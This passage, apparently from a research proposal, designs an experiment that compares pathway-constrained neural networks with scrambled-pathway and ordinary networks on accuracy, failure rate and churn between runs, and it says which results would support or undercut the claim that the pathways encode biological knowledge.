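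Every kind of network would get the same number of tuning trials, on separate validation data. The measures would be average accuracy, failure rate, the spread in accuracy among successful runs, churn, and how well the pathway importance scores agree between runs. With sixty runs, the experiment can detect a drop of about 30% in the spread. The uncertainty in churn should be estimated by resampling whole runs, because pairs of runs that share a run are not independent. The experiment needs about 6,500 final runs. Picard's 10,000 runs with larger networks took 83 hours on one graphics processor, so the computing time is manageable.

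The strongest evidence for encoded knowledge would be that networks with the correct pathways have less churn, fewer failures and better accuracy than networks with scrambled pathways, with half-scrambled networks in between. The advantage should shrink as the training set grows, because the data would then supply more of the same information.

Correct and scrambled pathways might instead reduce churn equally, while only the correct ones improve accuracy. That result would match the linear model and would mean that limiting the connections makes runs agree whether or not the biology is right. If correct and scrambled pathways performed equally on every measure, the biological knowledge in the correct ones would have contributed nothing.

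Sceptics would be right if networks built with the correct pathways had as much churn as ordinary networks or failed more often. They would also be partly right if predictions agreed more closely between runs but importance scores still changed, because the explanations would still depend on the starting weights.

Averages of five ordinary networks are the practical benchmark for the pathway networks. If the averages did as well on accuracy, failures and churn, anyone who could do five times the training would need the pathways only for interpretation.
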